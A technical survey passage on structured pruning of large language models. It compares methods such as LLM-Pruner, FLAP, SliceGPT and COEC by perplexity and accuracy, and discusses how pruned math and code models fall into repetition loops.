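A neuron has weights in three matrices, which must be removed together. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) finds such groups automatically. It starts from any unit in the network, adds every unit that depends only on it, and repeats this step until the group stops growing. In LLaMA models, each group is a neuron, an attention head or a hidden dimension.

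The score for each weight is an estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight became zero:

$$I_w = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,w\right|$$

The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and $w$ is the weight's distance from zero. Older methods dropped the product of the two because training ends where the gradients are close to zero. LLM-Pruner calibrates on only ten 128-token passages from outside the training data, where the gradients are not close to zero. It adds up the scores in each group and deletes the lowest-scoring groups in each block.

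Ma, Fang and Wang compared this score with two simple alternatives on the first LLaMA-7B, which has a perplexity of 12.6 in their test set-up:

| Groups deleted | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 582 | 39,266 |
| Random | 27.5 | 3,888 |
| Lowest gradient score | 19.1 | 112 |

Deleting the groups with the smallest weights is far worse than deleting groups at random, probably because some small weights have very large inputs, as in magnitude pruning of single weights.

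Deleting whole groups matters even more than scoring them well. When Ma, Fang and Wang chose deletions separately for each matrix at a pruning ratio of 20 per cent, perplexity rose to 68,378, presumably because the surviving rows of one matrix no longer matched those of the next. Deleting hidden dimensions with the same gradient score gave a perplexity of 74.6 at the same ratio, compared with 19.1 for neurons and heads. Deleting a hidden dimension also cuts into the first and last layers, which are the most sensitive.

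LLM-Pruner normally ends with a short round of fine-tuning on about 50,000 instruction examples, which trains a small correction to each matrix. On the original LLaMA-7B, this lowered perplexity from 19.1 to 17.6 at a pruning ratio of 20 per cent and from 112 to 38 at 50 per cent.

### FLAP: replacing a neuron with its average

An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that some units hardly vary from one input to another. A constant can stand in for such a unit. The down matrix computes its output $y$ as a sum over neurons, each contributing its activation $x_j$ times a column of weights $W_{:,j}$. FLAP keeps some terms of this sum and replaces the activations in the others with their averages on the calibration text:

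$$y \approx \sum_{j\ \text{kept}} W_{:,j}\,x_j + \sum_{j\ \text{removed}} W_{:,j}\,\bar{x}_j$$

The second sum is a fixed vector, known as a bias, so the model can store it and drop the neurons. The error from removing neuron $j$ is $W_{:,j}(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, and its average squared size gives the score:

$$S_j = \text{Var}(x_j)\cdot\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert_2^2$$

Suppose two neurons have weight columns of size 1. Neuron A's activation alternates between 4.9 and 5.1, and neuron B's between 0 and 2. A structured version of Wanda, which multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the activations, deletes B and leaves a typical error of 1.4. FLAP deletes A, whose activation varies less, and adds its average of 5 to the bias, which leaves an error of 0.1. Replacing B with its average of 1 would still leave an error of 1 on every token.

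FLAP then decides how many units each layer loses. It standardises the scores within each layer and block type, corrects for the fact that a head in LLaMA-7B has about 171 times as many weights as a neuron, and ranks all heads and neurons in one list. This step mattered more than the choice of score. When 50 per cent of the original LLaMA-7B was pruned, pruning every layer and block equally gave a perplexity of 57.6 with FLAP's score and 84.8 with a Wanda-like score. With the single ranking, the two scores gave 31.8 and 34.1. LLM-Pruner did slightly worse with a single ranking of its raw gradient scores than with ranking within blocks (20.8 against 19.1 at 20 per cent), probably because raw scores from different layers aren't on the same scale.

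### SliceGPT: rotating, then deleting

SliceGPT removes hidden dimensions, the units that LLM-Pruner handled worst. Ashkboos and colleagues first tried deleting the columns with the smallest norms, but perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few columns. This happened because information in the hidden vector is spread over many positions. For example, deleting either position from the vectors (3, 3), (−2, −2) and (1, 1) causes a large error, but after a 45-degree rotation the second number is always zero and can be deleted without error.

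To find a good rotation, SliceGPT runs calibration text through the model and collects the vectors $X$ that enter each block. It uses the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$ as the new axes, which is principal component analysis. The rotation is harmless because the normalisation step between blocks only divides each vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change.

Each block gets its own rotation, so the skip connections have to convert from one set of axes to the next. This adds a square matrix for every block.

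### What each method counts as its ratio

LLM-Pruner and FLAP aim to remove a set share of a model's parameters. To remove 20 per cent of LLaMA-7B's 6.74 billion parameters, LLM-Pruner deletes 25 per cent of the groups in layers 5 to 30, which leaves 5.42 billion. To remove 50 per cent, it deletes 60 per cent of the groups in layers 4 to 30, which leaves 3.35 billion. FLAP removes slightly more than its target. At the 20 per cent setting, it removes 25 per cent and leaves 5.07 billion parameters. At the 50 per cent setting, it removes 52 per cent and leaves 3.26 billion.

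SliceGPT's pruning ratio is the share of hidden dimensions it removes. Slicing shrinks every original matrix by that share, but it also adds a new matrix to the skip connection of each of LLaMA-2-7B's 64 blocks. Slicing 50 per cent of the dimensions therefore removes about 46 per cent of the parameters, and slicing 30 per cent removes about 22. At 10 per cent the model grows, because slicing deletes 0.67 billion parameters and adds 0.87 billion.

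SliceGPT's curve should therefore be shifted left before it is compared with the other two, by a few percentage points at a pruning ratio of 50% and by much more at low ratios.

### Perplexity from 10 to 80 per cent

In *Model Hemorrhage*, Ma and colleagues ran all three methods on LLaMA-2-7B:

| Ratio | LLM-Pruner | LLM-Pruner, fine-tuned | FLAP | SliceGPT | SliceGPT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
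| 10% | 13.8 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 5.65 | 5.46 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 8.4 | 16.3 | 6.49 | 6.06 |
| 30% | 27.5 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 8.15 | 6.90 |
| 40% | 70.1 | 16.1 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 8.14 |
| 50% | 317 | 24.5 | 42.8 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| 60% | – | – | – | 32.0 | 13.9 |
| 70% | – | – | – | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| 80% | – | – | – | 163 | 35.0 |

The columns almost certainly mix two scales. The LLM-Pruner and FLAP papers both report 12.6 for the unpruned first-generation LLaMA-7B, while Sun and colleagues measured 7.26 for the same model after Wanda zeroed half its weights. A pruned model wouldn't beat the unpruned one by that much, so the tests must differ. One likely cause is the length of the test passages, since a model predicts worse with less context. The untuned LLM-Pruner column and the FLAP column start near 13 and seem to use the higher scale.

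This undermines the comparison between LLM-Pruner with and without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning appears to lower the loss by 0.75 at a pruning ratio of 10 per cent, but in the original LLM-Pruner experiments it lowered the loss by 0.08 at 20 per cent. Most of the apparent gain at low ratios probably comes from the change of scale.

Steps within a column are safer to compare. The next table converts them to added loss, with Wanda's unstructured curve for reference:

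| Step | LLM-Pruner | FLAP | SliceGPT | Wanda (single weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20% | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 20 to 30% | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 30 to 40% | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 40 to 50% | 1.51 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 50 to 60% | – | – | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 60 to 70% | – | – | 0.63 | 1.82 |
| 70 to 80% | – | – | 1.00 | 4.31 |

Under the same 0.3 rule as for single weights, FLAP and SliceGPT reach their turning point at a pruning ratio of 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Wanda and 60 per cent for SparseGPT. LLM-Pruner without fine-tuning reaches it by 10 per cent.

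Ma and colleagues conclude that structured pruning makes the model collapse at around 50 per cent. That describes LLM-Pruner without fine-tuning fairly well, but not SliceGPT, whose loss rises by 0.4 to 0.5 at each step between 30 and 60 per cent, without a sudden jump at 50. The SliceGPT paper reports similar numbers, with a perplexity of 5.47 for the dense model, 6.64 at 20 per cent, 8.12 at 30 and 17.2 at 50.

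FLAP increases loss less in larger models. At a pruning ratio of 50 per cent, it raises the loss of the first LLaMA by 0.92 for the model with 7 billion weights, 0.81 for 13 billion, 0.75 for 30 billion and 0.62 for 65 billion.

At low pruning ratios, multiple-choice accuracy can rank methods differently from perplexity. When An and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B by 20 per cent with the structured version of Wanda, perplexity rose from 12.6 to 22.1, but average accuracy on seven commonsense tests was 63.4 per cent, against 63.3 for the dense model. FLAP had better perplexity, at 14.6, but slightly lower accuracy, at 62.1 per cent. At 50 per cent pruning, both measures favour FLAP, which has an accuracy of 50.4 per cent. Structured Wanda's accuracy is 37.8 per cent, barely above the 36 expected from guessing.

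### Why OPT slices more easily than LLaMA

Ma and colleagues also used SliceGPT to compare LLaMA-3-8B with OPT-6.7B. Perplexity rose significantly at pruning ratios above 50 per cent for LLaMA-3-8B, but only above 70 per cent for OPT-6.7B. These thresholds come from perplexity curves, so the rise may start at lower ratios, before it is visible on the graph.

The SliceGPT paper reports a similar contrast at lower ratios. Slicing 30 per cent adds 0.14 to the loss of OPT-6.7B and 0.40 to that of LLaMA-2-7B. Ashkboos and colleagues attribute the difference to the eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each direction carries. The variation is more evenly spread in LLaMA-2-7B, so there are fewer directions with little variation to delete.

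Measured by loss, larger OPT models tolerate slicing much better than smaller ones, but size makes little difference for LLaMA-2. Slicing at 30 per cent adds 0.05 to the loss of OPT-66B and 0.42 to that of LLaMA-2-70B. The larger LLaMA-2 model does keep more of its accuracy, falling from 76.6 to 66.1 per cent across five multiple-choice tests, while LLaMA-2-7B falls from 69.0 to 51.5 per cent.

Varying the slicing ratio by layer doesn't help LLaMA-2 either. At about 25 per cent slicing overall, it improved OPT-6.7B's perplexity from 12.10 to 11.94 but worsened LLaMA-2-7B's from 6.84 to 7.63.

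### Half the weights, three patterns

Comparisons between SliceGPT and Wanda change many things at once. Semi-structured pruning offers a cleaner test, because the same method can remove the same 50 per cent of the weights under a stricter or looser rule about where the zeros go. Ma and colleagues did this on LLaMA-2-7B, again measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Method | Anywhere | 4:8 | 2:4 | Loss added by 2:4 over "anywhere" |
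|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 14.9 | 16.5 | 54.4 | 1.30 |
| Wanda | 6.3 | 7.7 | 10.5 | 0.51 |
| SparseGPT | 6.1 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 0.29 |

All three methods do worse as the pattern becomes more regular. SparseGPT degrades least, probably because it adjusts the surviving weights and can make up for some of the bad pruning choices the pattern requires. At the same nominal ratio, SliceGPT reaches 19.5, more than double SparseGPT's result under the 2:4 pattern.

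### Why regularity costs accuracy

Part of this can be shown for a single matrix. Suppose that, for any mask, we adjust the remaining weights to match the dense matrix's outputs as closely as possible.

Every 2:4 mask is also a 4:8 mask, because two neighbouring groups of four, with two zeros each, make a group of eight with four zeros. Every 4:8 mask and every mask that deletes half of the columns is also an unstructured mask with half its entries zero. The best such unstructured mask therefore can't have a larger error than the best of these structured masks.

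Pruning methods differ greatly in how freely they can place zeros. For eight neighbouring weights in a row, the 2:4 rule allows 36 patterns, the 4:8 rule allows 70, and pruning without a rule allows 256. Deleting neurons also allows any of the 256 patterns in one row of LLaMA-2-7B's down matrix, but the other 4,095 rows must then have the same pattern.

That repetition hurts when different outputs rely on different inputs. Suppose that two outputs each draw on two uncorrelated inputs, and that the contributions have these sizes:

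| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 5 |

Unstructured pruning can delete the two small contributions, for a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. Structured pruning has to delete a whole column, and deleting either one gives a squared error of 25 + 1 = 26, half the total of 52. Unless some neurons contribute little to every output, deleting neurons removes large contributions along with the small ones.

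Practical pruning methods can break the rule because it compares the best possible masks, which nobody can find for a large matrix. In the table above, magnitude pruning with no pattern constraint scores 14.9, while SparseGPT under the 2:4 pattern scores a better 8.1. Choosing which weights to remove more carefully and adjusting the rest afterwards helps more here than loosening the pattern.

The argument also applies to only one matrix and one calibration sample. It doesn't guarantee lower perplexity on new text after errors have passed through 32 layers, and it doesn't cover methods that do more than mask. SliceGPT rotates a matrix before deleting parts of it, so in the original coordinates the result is a dense matrix of lower rank, which no mask of zeros could produce. At 80 per cent pruning, SliceGPT has a perplexity of 163 and unstructured Wanda 4,262, although Wanda had more freedom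 in placing its zeros.

### Repairing the surviving weights, 2025 and 2026

More recent work still removes whole columns but focuses on correcting the weights that remain. FLAP's bias corrects only the average error, as in the neuron B example. A fuller repair refits the remaining weights by least squares to reproduce the dense layer's output on the calibration text. Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *COEC* that this overfits the small calibration sample and performs unreliably across models. An and colleagues got no reasonable results from a structured version of SparseGPT, which also refits weights, and overfitting may be part of the reason.

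COEC allows a more limited change. If $W_K$ holds the surviving columns, the repaired matrix is

$$\widetilde{W} = Q_\ell\,W_K^{(S)}\,Q_r$$

Here $Q_\ell$ and $Q_r$ are rotations, and $W_K^{(S)}$ is $W_K$ with its singular values (the strengths with which it passes on different directions) rescaled. An earlier method, RCPU, rotates only on the output side, through $Q_\ell$. Yu, Ling and colleagues argue that this misses the main damage, because deleting columns changes the inputs and how they vary together. In every layer they examined, pruning had substantially rotated the input directions, which an output rotation does not change. COEC alternates between the two rotations for up to 50 rounds. It sets the rescaling strength separately for each layer, using a formula that penalises overfitting the calibration sample.

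Yu, Ling and colleagues tested COEC on Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models at several pruning ratios. With the same columns removed, COEC gave lower perplexity than FLAP's bias and RCPU on every model and better multiple-choice accuracy in most settings. The advantage grew with the pruning ratio, as it did for weight updates in unstructured pruning. Any such repair is limited, because the surviving neurons can recreate a deleted neuron's contribution only to the extent that their own activity predicts it.

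In *NIRVANA*, Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025) focus instead on choosing which units to remove. Like LLM-Pruner, they score units by gradient times weight, but they use the gradient of the model's output (the average of its highest next-token scores) rather than of the loss. They argue that low-scoring units have little effect on the model's current answers or on how it would respond to later fine-tuning. NIRVANA ranks all neurons and heads together, as FLAP does, and uses a separate setting to balance cuts between attention and feed-forward blocks. On Llama-3, Qwen and T5 models, they report better results than earlier structured methods at similar ratios.

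The choice of calibration text also affects accuracy after structured pruning. When Ashkboos and colleagues sliced LLaMA-2-7B by 20 per cent, average accuracy on their five tests was 58.2 per cent with Wikipedia text and 63.7 per cent with Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. At 30 per cent, the scores were 51.5 and 57.9. The effect can vary widely between tests. With FLAP at 50 per cent, switching the calibration text from C4 to Wikipedia lowered average accuracy by only two points, but HellaSwag fell from 52.1 to 43.7 per cent.

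Two further methods, FANG and *GPrune-LLM* (2026), aim to reduce the bias that the calibration sample introduces into structured pruning. *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (2025), which introduces FANG, attributes the problem to scoring all neurons the same way, regardless of the kind of text they respond to. FANG groups neurons by the type of context they process and takes these groups into account when pruning, so that a specialised neuron isn't removed merely because the calibration text rarely activates it.

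## Removing 5 to 35 per cent of neurons from math and code models

FANG protects specialised neurons because a general model has to handle many kinds of text. A model that only solves mathematics problems might manage without the neurons that respond mainly to conversation. Siam and colleagues tested this idea on four Qwen2.5 models, two specialised in mathematics and two in code, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights each. They deleted between 5 and 35 per cent of the neurons, in steps of five percentage points, and placed a "robustness threshold" at around 15 to 20 per cent, although their scores give that figure little support.

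### Choosing neurons by what they respond to

The method needs two sets of prompts. Target prompts come from the model's speciality, and "distractor" prompts contain general questions and everyday conversation. For each prompt, Siam and colleagues record the absolute activation of every neuron (the gated product that enters the down matrix) and average it over the tokens. The selectivity score is the standardised difference between the two sets:

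$$S_n = \frac{\bar{a}_n^{\,T} - \bar{a}_n^{\,D}}{\sigma_n}$$

Here $\bar{a}_n^{\,T}$ and $\bar{a}_n^{\,D}$ are neuron $n$'s average activations on target and distractor prompts, and $\sigma_n$ measures how much its activation varies. A positive score means the neuron is more active on mathematics (or code) than on the distractors. The method deletes the lowest-scoring neurons within each feed-forward block, removing the same number from every layer, and leaves the attention blocks unchanged.

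The number of remaining neurons must be divisible by 128, so small models can only be pruned in coarse steps. A feed-forward block in Qwen2.5-1.5B has 8,960 neurons, or 70 groups of 128. Five per cent of that is 3.5 groups, so the first cut has to be either 4.3 or 5.7 per cent.

The score compares activity on two kinds of text and says little about how useful a neuron is. Siam and colleagues acknowledge this with examples like the following:

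| Neuron | Activation on mathematics | Activation on distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

If the activations of neurons A and B vary equally, the method deletes A before B, although A is three times as active as B on mathematics. If their columns in the down matrix are also the same size, deleting A changes the block's output on a mathematics problem three times as much as deleting B. At low pruning ratios, there may be enough irrelevant neurons for this not to matter. At higher ratios, the method removes more neurons like A.

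### The 7B math model on GSM8K

GSM8K is a collection of school-level word problems, with 1,319 in its standard test set. Siam and colleagues score it by exact match, and the 7B math model lost accuracy as follows:

| Neurons removed | Share of all parameters | Points lost in this step | Total points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 15% | 11.2% | 3.0 | 5.3 |
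| 20% | 15.0% | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| 25% | 18.7% | 2.8 | 11.6 |
| 30% | 22.4% | 14.2 | 25.8 |
| 35% | 26.2% | 10.8 | 36.6 |

The model's score falls by 3.0, 3.5 and 2.8 points over the three steps from 10 to 25 per cent, with no sharp change at 15 or 20. It then falls by 14.2 points from 25 to 30 per cent, five times as much as in the step before. This model's turning point is therefore 25 per cent of its neurons, or about 19 per cent of its parameters.

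The accuracy lost per step also rises at 10 per cent, from 1.1 to 3.0 points, but this smaller change may be noise. If about a hundred answers change from right to wrong or back at each step, the standard error of a step is roughly 0.75 points, and the 1.9-point difference between the two steps is less than two standard errors of that difference. The jump after 25 per cent is far too large for noise to explain.

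A pruning limit of 15 to 20 per cent of neurons makes more sense for someone willing to lose between five and nine points on GSM8K.

Even the break at 25 per cent partly reflects the way exact match responds to errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the dense model solves 95 per cent of the problems and that pruning adds $m$ fatal mistakes to the average solution, scattered at random. The chance that a solution escapes all of them is $e^{-m}$, so accuracy is $95e^{-m}$ per cent. The measured losses put $m$ at 0.013 after the first cut and at 0.49 after the last. If $m$ grew by the same factor at every step in between, 1.84, the losses would look like this:

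| Step | Measured loss | Loss with steady growth in mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 to 10% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 to 15% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 15 to 20% | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 20 to 25% | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 25 to 30% | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| 30 to 35% | 10.8 | 14.5 |

The smooth curve in the right-hand column also falls slowly at first and then steeply, although it has no built-in threshold ratio. The measured drop is somewhat more sudden. At 30 per cent the measured score is 3.7 points below the curve, about three times the sampling error, so some of the break is probably real.

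One possible cause is that the method removes the same share of neurons from every layer. Siam and colleagues found that early layers contain mostly distractor-leaning neurons, while middle layers respond more to the target task. Later layers also respond more to the target task in the math models, but shift back towards the distractors in the code models. If only a quarter of the neurons in a late layer of a math model lean towards the distractors, a pruning ratio above 25 per cent also removes neurons that are more active on mathematics, even if distractor-leaning neurons remain in an early layer. Siam and colleagues didn't try pruning layers by different amounts, which would test this directly.

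### The code models and a test of 164 problems

Siam and colleagues tested the code models on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. An answer counted as correct if the function passed its tests within three seconds. The models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding) and could generate up to 512 tokens per answer. A script removed any explanation around the code.

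On this test the 7B code model declines almost steadily, with no ratio at which the damage clearly accelerates. The 1.5B code model loses 15 points in the first step, and any turning point would lie below 5 per cent. A threshold of 15 to 20 per cent therefore fits neither code model, and it is too low for the 7B math model.

HumanEval is too small to show much more than that. One problem is worth 0.61 points, and the standard error of a score $p$ is

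$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{164}}$$

which is 3.1 points at a score of 80 per cent and 3.9 points at 50 per cent. Comparisons between two versions of a model are somewhat more precise, because both attempt the same problems. Say that one more cut makes the model fail 16 problems it used to solve and solve 8 that it used to fail. The net loss is 4.9 points, with a standard error of 3.0. A true loss of five points at every step could therefore produce measured losses anywhere from about −1 to 11. The 15-point drop in the small code model is larger than that, equivalent to about 25 problems, and is almost certainly real. But a nearly straight line on HumanEval could hide a moderate bend.

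Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, reduced one source of this noise by sampling 512 answers per problem on HumanEval+, which has the same number of problems as HumanEval but stricter tests. They used the gradient score from LLM-Pruner to choose which neurons to delete. Qwen3.5-9B solved 59.8 per cent of the problems on an average attempt with 25 per cent of its neurons removed, and 13.1 per cent with 50 per cent removed.

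The unpruned smaller models are the more useful comparison. Qwen3.5-4B has as many neurons per block as the 9B model after a 25 per cent cut, and it solved 78.7 per cent. Qwen3.5-2B matches the 9B model after a 50 per cent cut, and it solved 49.2 per cent. The pruned model lost to its unpruned counterpart on both mathematics tests and the other coding test too. For someone choosing a model, a 25 per cent cut can already be too deep even if the curve hasn't yet broken, because a smaller dense model does the job better. (The pruned 9B model is also still larger in other respects, with wider vectors between its layers.)

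Song and Zheng also found a reason to expect different curves for different tasks. They took the problems that an unpruned model solved on every single attempt, split them by the length of its answers, and then removed 30 per cent of the neurons:

| Model and test | Average answer length, shorter and longer half (tokens) | Accuracy after pruning, shorter and longer half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, HumanEval+ | 137 and 286 | 66.2% and 47.9% |
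| GLM-4.7-Flash, HumanEval+ | 105 and 217 | 88.7% and 61.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Minerva | 464 and 898 | 95.9% and 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Minerva | 283 and 496 | 82.5% and 58.6% |

Minerva is a set of 272 mathematics and science questions. Both models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many small feed-forward blocks. In every row, longer answers lost more accuracy, which is consistent with mistakes accumulating token by token. But longer answers also tend to come from harder questions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of length and difficulty. Length also doesn't explain all of the loss, since Qwen3.6 lost more on short programs than on much longer Minerva solutions.

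### How much of the curve belongs to the scoring rule

Siam and colleagues ran each experiment once, with one scoring rule. Qian, Qi and Chen (2026), in *Relative Kinetic Utility*, show how much can depend on both choices. They removed 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the units from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with five different rules and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the standard deviation across seeds:

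| Rule | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Kinetic Utility | 40.8 ± 0.7 | 12.3 ± 0.2 | 2.3 ± 0.2 |
| Gradient times weight | 27.0 ± 0.7 | 8.4 ± 0.2 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
| GISP | 26.0 ± 13.3 | 3.6 ± 3.2 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Structured Wanda | 9.7 ± 0.0 | 2.0 ± 0.0 | 1.4 ± 0.0 |
| NIRVANA | 7.3 ± 1.0 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The first rule multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient that measures its effect on the model's final hidden vector, then divides by the layer's total so that neurons in different layers can be ranked together. GISP and NIRVANA also remove attention heads, and the rules used different calibration texts, so the scores don't cleanly rank the rules. Still, the same model at the same nominal ratio scores between 7 and 41 per cent across the rules.

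The spread for GISP at 30 per cent, 13.3 points, is nearly as large as the drop that Siam and colleagues measured after 25 per cent. Nothing suggests that their method is that unstable, and the gradient rule and structured Wanda hardly vary, but one run can't settle whether theirs is. Qian and colleagues found that changing FANG's calibration text didn't change how many neurons remained in each layer, but of the neurons kept with either text, only about two thirds were kept with both.

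The calibration text matters at least as much as the pruning rule. When Qian and colleagues replaced Wikipedia text with GSM8K training questions, without the answers, the average over three mathematics tests rose from 24.9 to 46.0 per cent at a pruning ratio of 40 per cent. At 50 per cent it rose from 19.7 to 39.4, which is higher than the 37.5 that Wikipedia calibration gave at 30 per cent. Siam and colleagues select neurons with prompts from the model's own speciality, which probably puts their turning point at a higher pruning ratio than a general calibration text would.

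### Random cuts and reversed cuts

Siam and colleagues also deleted neurons at random to test whether the selectivity score was useful. Selective pruning consistently kept more accuracy than random deletion, so the score helps somewhat to identify which neurons matter.

Deleting the highest-scoring neurons instead of the lowest-scoring ones does much more damage. When Siam and colleagues did this, the models came close to failure at about 5 per cent and collapsed almost completely at about 10 per cent, often looping or producing nonsense. Removing the lowest-scoring 10 per cent deletes the same number of weights, but the 7B math model lost only 2.3 points.

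Ten per cent of the neurons in a 7B model is about 53,000 neurons. General models can collapse after losing far fewer if researchers remove neurons chosen for their importance across many tasks. Siam and colleagues instead tested whether the neurons that matter for mathematics or code differ from those that matter for conversation.

The test compared the pruned models' answers to distractor prompts with the original models' answers, scoring similarity with two standard text-comparison tools, BERTScore for questions and SBERT for dialogue. After reverse pruning, the models scored near zero on the target task but still answered the distractor prompts much as before. Selective pruning changed the distractor answers most while sparing the target task. If reverse pruning simply did more general damage, the distractor answers should have changed too, so the result is decent evidence for specialised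 neurons.

The two measurements aren't equally strict, however, which may explain some of the contrast. A solution on GSM8K fails if one step is wrong, while a chat reply can change a good deal and still count as similar. Another possible cause is that the highest-scoring neurons produce mathematical notation or code syntax, which a model needs to write any acceptable answer. Deleting them would then ruin the score whether or not they contribute to the reasoning.

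### Loops before and after the answer

Pruning also makes models more likely to repeat themselves. Siam and colleagues let each model write up to 1,024 tokens with no special stopping rule and counted "traps", answers that ended in endless repetition. Unpruned models produced traps on fewer than 1 per cent of problems, and the rate rose with the pruning ratio.

In a Type 1 trap, the model reasons properly and gives a final answer in the right format, but then fails to produce the token that ends the text and keeps repeating symbols or phrases. In a Type 2 trap, the reasoning breaks down early or halfway through, and the output turns into repeated symbols or nonsense before any answer appears.

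Loops necessarily lower accuracy only when they start before the model has given its answer. The 7B math model often got trapped in loops but was still highly accurate, because most of them started after the answer. Siam and colleagues could prevent these later loops with a rule that stops the text as soon as it contains a complete boxed expression. A stopping rule can't help when a solution breaks down before reaching an answer, which happened more often as the pruning ratio rose.

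A single trap rate therefore mixes a nuisance with a real failure, and it can rise sharply without accuracy falling sharply at the same point. The rate can even fall as the model gets worse. *ShortOPD* (2026) found that when whole layers were deleted, repetition increased steadily until about 12 layers were gone. After that, the text was so incoherent that loops no longer formed, and measured repetition dropped.

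### Why a model that has the answer keeps going

Siam and colleagues attribute the loops to damaged prediction of the end-of-text token. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, looked more closely at a similar failure in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. They used SparseGPT to set individual weights to zero, so their pruning ratios are not comparable with percentages of neurons removed.

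They first took the problems that the unpruned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and checked what happened to them after pruning:

| Sparsity | Still correct | Never finished | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |

Nearly all of the additional accuracy loss between 50 and 60 per cent sparsity comes from outputs that never finish. At 60 per cent sparsity, 41 per cent of these unfinished outputs contained the correct answer, which typically appeared after about 2,100 tokens, well before the limit of 16,384. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens recovered at most three more correct solutions in any setting.

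Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the pruned models could still identify a good place to stop. They gave each pruned model the unpruned model's reasoning and measured the probability it assigned to the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the unpruned model had stopped. On MATH-500 this probability was 0.996 at 50 per cent sparsity, 0.924 at 60 per cent and 0.04 at 70 per cent. Up to 60 per cent sparsity, the models could still identify the end of a solution when given the reasoning that led to it.

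When the pruned models generated their own text, they got stuck repeating themselves. Nguyen and colleagues started continuations from points where the correct answer had already appeared and checked whether each new paragraph largely repeated an earlier one. In the unpruned 7B model, a repeated paragraph was followed by another 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent at 50 per cent sparsity, so loops were much more likely to continue once they began. The chance of moving from new material into repetition rose more slowly, from 2.6 per cent to 4.3 per cent at 50 per cent sparsity and 8.5 per cent at 70 per cent.

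A weakened end-token prediction remains a natural explanation for the after-answer loops that Siam and colleagues describe, because those loops start once the model has finished its solution and should produce the end token, whereas the reasoning models mostly loop before committing to an answer. But this result means that a pruned model can fail to stop even when its stopping signal is intact.

### Greedy decoding makes loops more common

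The way a model picks its next token also affects the trap rate, the share of outputs that consist mostly of repetition. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, removed 25 per cent of the width of a Llama model with LLM-Pruner, fine-tuned it and had it continue Wikipedia passages. The trap rate was 12.4 per cent with random sampling from the most likely tokens and 63.1 per cent with greedy decoding, compared with 5.9 and 26.6 per cent for the unpruned model.

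Lee and colleagues explain this by separating the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. If $R$ is the probability of entering a loop and $\rho$ the highest probability of remaining in it for one more token, then

$$P(\text{degenerate text}) \le R \cdot \rho^{\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of consecutive repeated tokens needed before the text counts as degenerate. Because $\rho$ is raised to the power $\ell$, small changes in it matter a lot. With $\ell = 60$, a loop that continues with probability 0.99 per token survives 55 per cent of the time, while one that continues with probability 0.95 survives 5 per cent of the time. Random sampling gives the model a chance to leave at every token. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, so once the repeated text is the most probable continuation, the model has no way out.

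Siam and colleagues used greedy decoding on HumanEval. A model that loops under greedy decoding may write acceptable text with sampling, so part of any trap rate measured this way comes from the decoding method rather than the removed neurons.

The pruning method can matter even more. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) compares two methods on mathematics problems at 50 per cent sparsity. With its own method, between 2 and 7 per cent of answers fell into loops, depending on the model. With TEAL, an earlier method that zeroes small activations while the model runs, 96 to 99 per cent did.

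Loops don't account for all the lost accuracy, either. Song and Zheng tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on programming problems that it had always solved before pruning and that needed relatively long answers. With 30 per cent of its neurons removed, it solved them on only 30 per cent of attempts. Just 2 per cent of attempts hit the token limit, so at least 68 per cent were wrong without reaching it. The pruned model still solved each problem at least once in 512 attempts. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that, in models that lose whole layers, repetition is a real side effect but doesn't fully explain the reasoning errors.

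### What LoRA fine-tuning recovers

Siam and colleagues also tried to repair the pruned models with LoRA, which adds small trained corrections, as in LLM-Pruner. They trained corrections to the attention matrices and the three feed-forward matrices for two epochs. Accuracy recovered substantially at every pruning ratio, with the largest gains in the most heavily pruned models, and the traps became less frequent.

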